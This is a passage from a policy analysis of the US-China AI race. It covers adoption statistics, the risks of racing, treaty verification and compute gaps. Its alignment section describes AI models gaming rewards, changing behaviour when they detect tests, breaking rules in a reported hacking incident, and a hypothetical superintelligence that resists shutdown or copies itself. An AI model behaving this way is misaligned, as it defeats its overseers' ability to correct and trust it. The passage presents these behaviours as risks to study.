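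The model assumes that a lone hunter can't catch the stag, which is the main point in dispute. Believers in a decisive strategic advantage think a lone hunter can catch it and keep all of it. If the United States could do so and eat for eight weeks, the top right cell would read 8 for the United States, and hunting the stag would beat hunting hares whatever China did. If China could do the same, both would race. Graylin's zero is a forecast about superintelligence, and the table can't be used to test it. The table does show how much American policy risks by assuming that forecast is wrong.

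### China's AI Plus policy

China's official policy gives Graylin a good deal of support. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan on 26 August and told ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It aims for China to become a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

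The percentages in these targets apply to devices and agents, but people often misquote them. Graylin told Lindsay that China meant to get AI into 70 percent of industry within four or five years and 90 percent within nine or ten, which also puts the dates too late. The devices include robots and AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables. A country could get much closer to such a target because people replaced their phones, even if its factories became no more productive.

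Much of the plan fits Ding's argument. The State Council wants AI skills training for workers, AI teaching at every level of education, and shared centres where companies can test applications. It also wants rules that tolerate some trial and error, and suggests that universities give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. A later plan for manufacturing, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises to show others how to use AI.

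But the State Council has not given up on the frontier, since it also asks for better AI chips, very large computing clusters, basic research on models and faster scientific discovery. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that Beijing expects true dominance to come from machines that can act by themselves in the physical world. If they are right, Beijing still seeks dominance, and its view of where the race leads falls between Michael's and Graylin's.

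### Who uses AI more

China's official statistics on AI adoption are inconsistent. On 1 December 2026, *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cited a figure from the country's planning agency that put AI's penetration rate in key industries above 80 percent. The same week, an industry ministry official said that just over 30 percent of manufacturers above a certain size had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The size threshold is normally 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in annual revenue, so the second figure excludes the smallest workshops.

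Both numbers could be true if the planning agency counts an industry or a company as penetrated once it uses AI anywhere. The ministry's figure is more useful because it gives the share of a known group of firms that has adopted the technology. Victor Seow, a historian of technology who reviewed Ding's book, warned about this kind of problem when he asked who decides what counts as successful uptake. Chinese officials with targets to meet have a strong incentive to count generously.

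Private surveys show the same pattern as the official ones, but they tend to cover the keenest users. Xinhua's *China Focus* (4 December 2026) reports a KPMG survey in which 81 percent of Chinese companies used AI agents in their IT departments, compared with 69 percent worldwide. In another survey, partly run by the recruitment site Zhaopin, 97.5 percent of Chinese professionals used AI at least once a week and 47.8 percent used it daily, up 16.3 percentage points from a year earlier.

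American figures look much lower, largely because of how the government collects them. The Census Bureau asks businesses of every size, including restaurants and plumbers, whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. In August 2025, just under 10 percent said yes. That figure is more than a year old and isn't comparable to KPMG's 81 percent. The available figures don't show which country's firms use AI more.

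Robots are easier to count. In 2024 China installed about 300,000 industrial robots and the United States about 35,000, Kahl said in the podcast, and Graylin puts the Chinese share of the world total at 54 percent. But China also has about eight or nine times as many factory workers, so the two countries added robots at roughly the same rate per worker. The raw totals matter for how much each country can make, which is Kahl's concern. They are weaker evidence of which country is better at diffusion. Many industrial robots also repeat a fixed routine and use little or no AI.

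Some Chinese factories have gone beyond that. At a plant in Nanjing run by the telecoms company ZTE, more than 80 AI agents decide which materials go where on the production line, and when. The company told Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) that this had cut the distance travelled to collect materials from over 400,000 metres a month to about 160,000. The plant is a showcase, and the same report mentions doubts about whether agents will bring reliable returns elsewhere.

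Chinese models have done best abroad among software developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, four of the six most used models in April 2026 were Chinese. By then people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 modified versions, according to Graylin. OpenRouter's rankings exclude people who go directly to ChatGPT or another American service, and download counts don't show how much people use a model afterwards.

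Kahl thinks China also has an advantage in poorer countries, where it can offer what he calls "AI in a box": adequate models and chips, along with the data centres, power and roads to support them. American companies go where customers have money. But the popularity of Chinese models abroad may give China less power than it seems to. Once a company in Nigeria has downloaded an open-weight model, it can keep running the model even if the Chinese government objects. China would have more leverage over a country whose data centres it had built and still maintained.

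### If AI can install itself

The main reply to Ding is that AI may not need decades to spread. The long lags he describes came from a shortage of people who could adapt a new technology to each workplace. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records and explain to the staff how to use it. AI would then supply the skill whose scarcity slowed the spread of earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility in the roundtable, asking whether AI's "self-replication" could become the main driver of its diffusion. Ding's response does not address the question.

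In one small example, Zhang Qianchao, a 29-year-old entrepreneur in Hangzhou who was new to selling abroad, told Xinhua that he used about 80 AI agents to build a custom baseball cap business in two months, from design to overseas delivery. He didn't have to wait for a university to train engineers. But his company was new and had no established habits to change, unlike a hospital or steelworks.

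Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Ding in 2023, thought that finance and an integrated national economy might also make diffusion faster this time, but he worried more about resistance. He quoted the historian Elting Morison on the ironworkers of 1857, who had the means to switch to steel but saw the new process as an attack on their way of life. Union contracts and licensing laws can hold back the use of AI, and AI can't pour concrete. Kahl expects job losses to become an issue in the 2028 American election, and thinks China's government is more relaxed about automation because the country's workforce is ageing.

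Fast diffusion would not by itself prove Michael right either. If cheap Chinese models can install themselves as well as expensive American ones can, both economies will change quickly and having the best model will still make little difference. Fast diffusion supports Michael's claim only if the best models are much better at installing themselves and the leader can keep them from its rivals.

The American government has begun to restrict access to AI models. Graylin told Lindsay that in the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic take a model offline because it could be used in cyberattacks. Two weeks later, he said, OpenAI had to get government approval for each customer of one of its models. A country that only rents a model over the internet has no copy to use if the supplier cuts it off. But a model that few people may use does little for the American economy, so the United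 States has to find a way to give its own firms access while shutting out foreign ones. Graylin doubts that this can work for long, since software leaks and rivals soon catch up.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, separates several questions that people disagree about. One is whether AI is heading for superintelligence or more uneven progress, and another is whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly or will find it ever slower and more expensive. Ding's view is strongest if progress is uneven and copying is easy, and Michael's is strongest if AI is heading for superintelligence and copying is hard.

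Businesses' experience with AI will provide some early evidence on those questions. If Ding is right, firms with few engineers and countries with weak technical education should lag years behind the leaders, even when they can buy the same models. If AI can install itself, small firms and poorer countries should catch up within a year or two of getting access.

Graylin says Chinese models within a few percent of the best American models cost about a tenth as much. If companies that try both keep paying ten times as much for the American ones, they must be getting something from the last few percent that benchmarks don't capture. If they switch, having the best model is worth less to an economy than Michael supposes.

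## The case that the race itself is the danger

Ding, Kahl and Graylin doubt that building the best AI first would bring dominance. Other critics think it might, and conclude that nobody should race for it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: China might win, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI, in which case no country would win.

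### Losing the race, or fighting over it

At most one country can win this kind of race, and it might not be the United States. If the winner will dominate, losing would be a disaster, so Michael's claim is a reason to avoid the race as well as a reason to try hard to win it. A country that was sure of winning could ignore the risk of losing, but Michael told the Senate that the American lead was 6 to 12 months, which doesn't guarantee a win.

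The danger of war comes partly from speed. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to push armies into automating more decisions, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. They worry most about nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if its leaders were killed, and a weak state that is falling behind might want something similar.

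AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence, disagree about who is stronger, and each go to war expecting to win.

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might also attack before that happens. Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over what looks like harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a rival's AI visibly improving itself might seem just as threatening. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already the most likely place for the United States and China to fight.

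This risk depends on what governments believe. Even if no AI could ever defeat a nuclear deterrent, a country might be quicker to attack if it feared that one could.

### Losing control of the AI

The third danger comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour they want. The reward only approximates what they want, and a capable model may find a way to earn it without doing what they intended. Rendall and colleagues cite the August 2026 reports on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as evidence that AI already knowingly breaks rules in pursuit of reward.

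Many different goals can produce good behaviour in training, so that behaviour doesn't show which goals a model has. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to pass its tests will act alike until the tests stop. Frontier models can now often detect tests, and some change their behaviour when they do.

A superintelligent AI with the wrong goal could be dangerous without hating anyone. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so it would have reason to gather them and to stop people from switching it off. It might copy itself to other machines or persuade somebody to leave it running.

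Rendall and colleagues accept that none of this is certain, and experts disagree about how likely it is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. In the recent incidents, models broke rules to finish a task, which is far less serious than taking over the world, and any claim about whether more capable models would go further is a forecast.

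But the strong version of Michael's claim depends on the same kind of forecast, which is why Bauschard asked whether the United States would still control an AI that powerful. Someone who expects AI to stay an ordinary tool can reasonably worry less about losing control of it, but also has much less reason to expect it to bring dominance.

### Why speed makes it worse

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain the effect of speed with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a "safety range", the most capable AI it could build or release safely, and a "capability frontier", the most capable AI it has actually built or released. Development is safe as long as the range stays ahead of the frontier. Safety research extends the range, and testing lets the developer see when the frontier is about to pass it.

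Testing helps only if the developer can stop when the results are bad, and a company or country that believes it must be first can't easily stop. Racing also gives researchers less time. If it makes development twice as fast, they have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they will have learned less by the time any given level of capability arrives.

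Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that powerful models can do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in this, but reply that several of the dangers would remain even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Such an AI could keep a dictator in power, for example. And however clever the models become, legislatures need time to pass laws and hostile governments need time to reach a settlement.

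Aschenbrenner thought a big lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use some of it to do safety work and then negotiate rules with everyone else from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find this optimistic because China would have to stand by while the United States built superintelligence, then accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to care enough about safety to slow down, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

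Another problem with this plan is that a lead of 6 to 12 months leaves little time to give up, and a government that thinks those months will decide who runs the world is the least likely to give up any of them.

### A smaller prize, and a rival with nothing to lose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. They picture AI improving through a long series of capability levels, and the leader's advantage may depend on how many levels ahead it is. A country at level 30 might overwhelm a country at level 15 but be unable to do much to one at level 29. Believers in a decisive strategic advantage tend to imagine instead that at some level the leader can defeat anyone who hasn't reached it.

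The leader would then have to get a long way ahead while its rivals distilled or stole its models. A rival that couldn't keep up even by copying could still try to stop the leader. It could sabotage the leader's data centres, attack them over the internet or, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments to consider all of these if defeat looks close, because a government that expects to lose everything has little reason to hold back. This danger grows as the leader pulls ahead.

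In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed turning this threat into a system of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each country would hold back from building superintelligence because it knew the others would sabotage the attempt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the idea seriously but think it may be unstable. If companies defend their data centres well against hackers and saboteurs, governments could only attack them with missiles, and a government might do so because it has misread what is happening inside one. Better algorithms would also make the largest data centres less necessary, so the threat of attack might only delay superintelligence. Countries don't agree on what AI development would provoke an attack either, and some might not know that any would.

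Nobody knows whether a government would go this far. Sabotage is plausible, since states already hack each other's computer systems, but it might delay the leader by only a few weeks. An attack big enough to end the programme would probably start a war. The argument shows that racing carries a serious risk, but not that the laggard would succeed in stopping the leader.

A very sudden lead would leave the rival no time to copy or sabotage anything, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI improving itself at that speed would be especially hard to control. The leading country would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it still controlled the AI.

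### Does it pay to race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice as a game, as Graylin does with his stag hunt. They start from the view of those who favour racing, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of a race between both countries, because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone, because of the smaller prize. With the United States and China as the players and the American payoff first, the result is:

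| Value of outcome (US, China) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that does better whatever the other country does. This is true in the strict sense, since if China holds back, the United States gets 3 whether or not it races. But if China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse in this table and sometimes better, so a cautious government would still race.

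Holding back becomes attractive only if the numbers change further. Suppose the danger of losing control lowers the value of racing alone from 3 to 2. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice if *p* is more than a half.

If a race between the two countries was likely enough to end in human extinction, it could be worse than losing to China, and the 1s in the last cell would become negative. The United States should then hold back even if China was certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their numbers, so their table probably understates their case. Whether the United States should race therefore depends heavily on the chance of losing control, which nobody can measure.

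They rely more on the argument that the table treats China's choice as fixed, when an American decision to race would make China more likely to race too. They say the two countries are not yet racing to AGI, citing the flow of talent between the countries, the number of open-weight frontier models and the modest sums governments were investing in them. Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not racing, and suggest that American companies with an interest in the matter have promoted the idea that it is.

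The evidence for this is mostly China's public actions and statements, so it can't rule out a secret programme. Some of it dates from 2025, and governments' interest in AI has grown since. But if China isn't racing to superintelligence, the United States has more to lose by provoking it.

### One race to win and another to avoid

Mark Beall, who worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon, tried to reconcile the two views when he testified in 2025 to the House committee on competition with China. He said the United States was in two races. The first was for an economic, military and geopolitical edge, and he wanted to win it by protecting American technology, cutting regulation and getting AI to soldiers and spies faster. The second was towards superintelligence, and he thought countries could only hope to survive it. He suggested a narrow dialogue with China about the second race, and perhaps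 a treaty if each side could check what the other was doing.

This would let Michael keep most of his policies, but both races use the same chips, data centres and researchers. A company that builds a better model to help engineers design missiles has probably also built one that is better at AI research. Beall's distinction helps define what a treaty should cover, but somebody would still have to decide where to draw the line between useful and dangerous models.

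The United States could also lower the danger by convincing China that it wouldn't use a decisive lead to destroy China. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could do this. They think it would be in America's own interest, since the aim is to prevent a Chinese attack. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the peace stable, even though this somewhat weakened its ability to win a nuclear war.

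But a government with bad intentions would make the same promises. It might even spend more to be believed, because it has more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. Spending money on a gesture therefore proves little. Criticism from other countries would also matter less to a country that had become far stronger than all of them. And the next president might not share the current one's intentions.

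Patell and Guest prefer commitments that would be hard to break. The United States could hand over assets that it would get back only if it kept its word, though no country has done anything quite like this. It could also train its AI to refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and if they did, China would have trouble confirming it.

But reassurance may not have to be perfect. China doesn't know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would get one, or whether Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. If Beijing thought each of these had an even chance, given the ones before it, it would see a one in eight chance of the worst outcome. If American restraint lowered the third probability to one in four, the overall chance would fall to one in sixteen, which might be enough to deter an attack.

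The same reasoning works in reverse. When the official in charge of the Pentagon's AI says that the winner will dominate, he gives China a reason to raise its estimate. One remark on a stage won't have much effect by itself, but the White House also made "global dominance" the stated aim of its plan.

### The argument of September 2026

The people discussing these ideas had mostly been academics and AI researchers. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public alarm about AI rose sharply, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026).

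Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of those two companies, then called for the United States and China to pace the development of AI together. Both had previously argued that democracies should get to powerful AI first. They also had commercial reasons to want a slowdown that covered everyone, since neither would have to slow down alone. Still, it is unusual for executives to ask for limits on their own main product.

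Michael replied that a country in the lead gains nothing from a treaty that slows it down. Trump went further in the middle of the month, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. He also insisted, in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the United States was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the American debate by alleging "fear-mongering".

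Xi Jinping arrived in Washington later that month for a state visit and held a summit with Trump on 24 and 25 September. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two leaders agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

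They did not agree on any limit to how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it. Trump in effect accepted Michael's view of the race. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

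### Would a treaty cost the leader its lead?

Michael's reply is partly right, but its strength depends on what the treaty limits. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind American ones. If both countries agree to stop at a fixed level of capability, China reaches that level eight months after the United States, and the American lead disappears. If they instead agree to develop AI at half the present speed, the American lead in capability stays the same, and China needs 16 months instead of eight to match today's American models.

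A shared speed limit therefore wouldn't require the United States to give up its lead, and pacing AI together sounds more like a speed limit than a ceiling. Michael's objection is stronger against a ceiling, or against a treaty that the United States obeys and China ignores. But even a ceiling would prevent China from building something more dangerous, which should matter to Michael because he spent much of his Senate testimony on what China might do with AI.

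He also assumes that the lead is safe to use. If the next generation of models might escape their developers' control, reaching it first is worth less, and perhaps nothing. The leading country has particular reason to care about this, because it would be the first to find out whether it can control a dangerous system. The objection doesn't apply to most of today's military uses of AI, which need care but not a treaty on superintelligence.

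Those who want a treaty face the harder question of how anyone would know if a country was cheating. Patell and Guest explain that an outsider would need to be confident that the AI systems it knows about lack the forbidden abilities, and that there are no others. Checking the first means inspecting models whose makers want to keep them secret. Checking the second might mean tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country to rule out hidden data centres.

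Compute is at least physical, so inspectors would have something to look for. Chips come from a small number of factories, and the biggest data centres use as much power as a city. But as algorithms improve, developers need less hardware for the same result. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available computers will eventually be enough to build superintelligence. A treaty based on counting chips would delay the problem, possibly for a long time, but not solve it permanently.

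Inspectors would also need penalties to back them up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing a treaty, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The belief that superintelligence would let one country dominate the world makes a treaty seem more urgent, but a country that held this belief might accept the sanctions and cheat anyway.

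Countries could reduce some of the danger without a treaty. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods for aligning AI in the same way, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison isn't exact, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, while a method for making AI follow instructions also makes it more useful to an army. Sharing these methods would still be the easiest measure to try.

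### What China says it wants

Chinese official documents show more concern about losing control of AI than Americans often acknowledge in debates about AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. A national standards committee's September 2024 safety framework lists the risk that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. In July 2025 the government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

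The 2023 document also says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes technological monopolies and attempts to cut countries out of the supply chain. Beijing would therefore be suspicious of a treaty that kept American companies ahead and American export controls in place. Its AI Plus plan still calls for better chips and larger computing clusters.

When Xi met Trump again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is consistent with what China has said since 2023. China offers to talk and to share some rules, but it does not offer in any of these documents to cap the capability of its models or to let foreign inspectors into its data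 centres.

Neither government has publicly proposed a specific limit to the other, so Michael can't fairly treat Chinese refusal as a fact. Supporters of a treaty can't treat Xi's words as consent either. The foreign ministry's talk of fear-mongering suggests that China would resist an agreement based on the premise that AI might kill everyone.

### Since the September summit

Three days after the summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This exchange would be useful because two governments that test models in the same way could later agree on what counts as a dangerous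 result.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The channel will work only if whoever receives an alert has the authority to act on it.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes a friendly meeting in Shenzhen and an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reports that the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. A single financial news site is thin evidence for such an agreement, especially as Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

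The next day Bessent described a more definite result. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new commitment covers much more than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is loose enough to include an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day from a list drawn up by AI. The commitment also restricts only how armies use AI, so both countries remain free to build more capable models as fast as they can.

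## How far ahead the United States is, and whether a lead can last

The United States leads China on almost every general measure of what frontier models can do, but estimates of its lead range from two months to a year. Michael's claim requires the lead to last, and his strongest defenders expect it to grow.

### Estimates from two months to a year

Michael told the Senate in May 2026 that the lead was 6 to 12 months, repeating a figure from Senator Slotkin's opening statement. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript shows that she had just mentioned a classified briefing on the race. Neither explained where the figure came from. It may rest on intelligence the public can't see or be a rounded version of public estimates.

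Graylin puts the U.S. lead at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. He says it narrowed while the United States tightened chip export controls, which he takes as evidence that the controls don't work. But he doesn't say who made either estimate, and the usage rankings he cites alongside them partly reflect price.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, put the American lead at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026). Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as Washington restricted chips and American companies cracked down on distillation.

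In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. That result is more than a year old and covers only one Chinese company. Converting the gap in scores into a lead in months would also require knowing when an American model first scored as well as DeepSeek's best.

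*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts the gap in scores between open-weight and proprietary models into a gap in time, using an index that combines many tests. It matches an open-weight model's score to the first publicly available proprietary model that did at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

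### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they were made on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. By Raschka's count it was 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. The lag grows daily until the next strong open-weight release cuts it.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Kimi. ByteDance keeps its Doubao model private, so a comparison of open-weight models leaves out one of China's most popular products.

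The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. If open-model developers do this more than the leaders, public benchmarks understate the gap. The private tests may also cover skills at which open models are weaker.

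A test also stops being informative once the models get nearly everything right. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored successive models on a fixed set of four benchmarks, with the best result set to 100. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5, so the gap had almost vanished. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model that September, and that model's advantage was on harder problems.

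User ratings make the gap look smaller still. On the website Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. The leading models score about 1,500 points, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a 40-point lead means winning about 56 percent of votes (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400))). Most people ask questions that both models can answer and then vote on style, so the ratings are a good guide to which chatbot people will like but a poor guide to which model can do research.

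The gap also varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag in hacking and computer security than Epoch's average across all skills. Graylin says Chinese models are well ahead of OpenAI's and Google's in video generation.

None of these methods covers models that companies have not released. Raschka points out that a company may have reached a given score with a private model long before the public saw it. The gap between the two countries' unreleased models could therefore be longer or shorter than the public gap, depending on whose developers hold models back for longer. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the two governments and their companies have little reason to reveal their progress or difficulties.

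Most of this evidence is consistent with a US lead of three to nine months. The lead is nearer three months on public tests and in everyday use, and nearer nine on private tests and specialised skills, which matter more to an argument about dominance.

### What a few months are worth

A lead of the same number of months is a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on mainly software tasks are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

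If the follower moves along the same curve *L* months later, the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as the follower's can. The last column below shows how long a task the follower's models could handle when the leader's reach 27 hours.

| Lead | Who gives it | Ratio of task lengths | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Graylin, low end | 1.5 | 18 hours |
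| 3 months | Raschka, for open-weight models | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, for open-weight models | 2.2 | 12 hours |
| 6 months | Slotkin and Michael, low end | 3.2 | 9 hours |
| 9 months | Wang, high end | 5.7 | 5 hours |
| 12 months | Slotkin and Michael, high end | 10 | 3 hours |

With a two-month lead, both countries have models that can do a couple of days' work. With a 12-month lead, one country's models can do more than three working days' work, while the other's can do only a morning's. A model that handles tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as useful, though, since plenty of valuable work comes in short pieces.

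The table assumes that the follower's models improve as fast as the leader's did at the same stage. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Mozilla fitted separate curves to METR's data and found that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. It put the open models 4.4 months behind, which on the closed models' curve means that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months.

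But METR's newer estimate of the doubling time at the frontier, 3.6 months, is slightly shorter than Mozilla's estimate for open models. If both estimates are right, the gap would widen very slowly. A small change in either one is enough to turn a closing gap into a widening one, so these curves alone are not enough to be confident about which is happening.

The longer record shows no clear trend in the lag. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. These figures don't fit well with Graylin's account of a gap that has shrunk from over a year to a few months, or with the idea that the leader has begun to pull away. But the same lag now means a larger gap in capability. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about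 every seven months, which made a three-month lead a factor of 1.3. The same lead is now a factor of 1.8.

### The American advantage in compute

Compute is the best reason to expect the lead to grow. Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first sold in 2022) that would do the same arithmetic.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to estimate the compute at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the researchers counted the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and worked out how much power the computers could draw. They excluded one zone whose buildings had too little cooling for AI chips. They estimated that the computers in the other four buildings could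 draw 286 megawatts in total, and three of those buildings appeared to be running.

They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside, and put the total at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, the Huawei site would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

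China could make up for smaller sites by having more of them, so national totals matter more than the size of individual sites. Wang puts US compute at about seven times China's, which matches Kahl's figures. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine times.

China can't easily close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip this year does about half as much arithmetic as an H100.

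Huawei's main problem for now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy. Chinese factories make little of it, so Huawei has relied on a stockpile of South Korean memory and on smuggling. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. American controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

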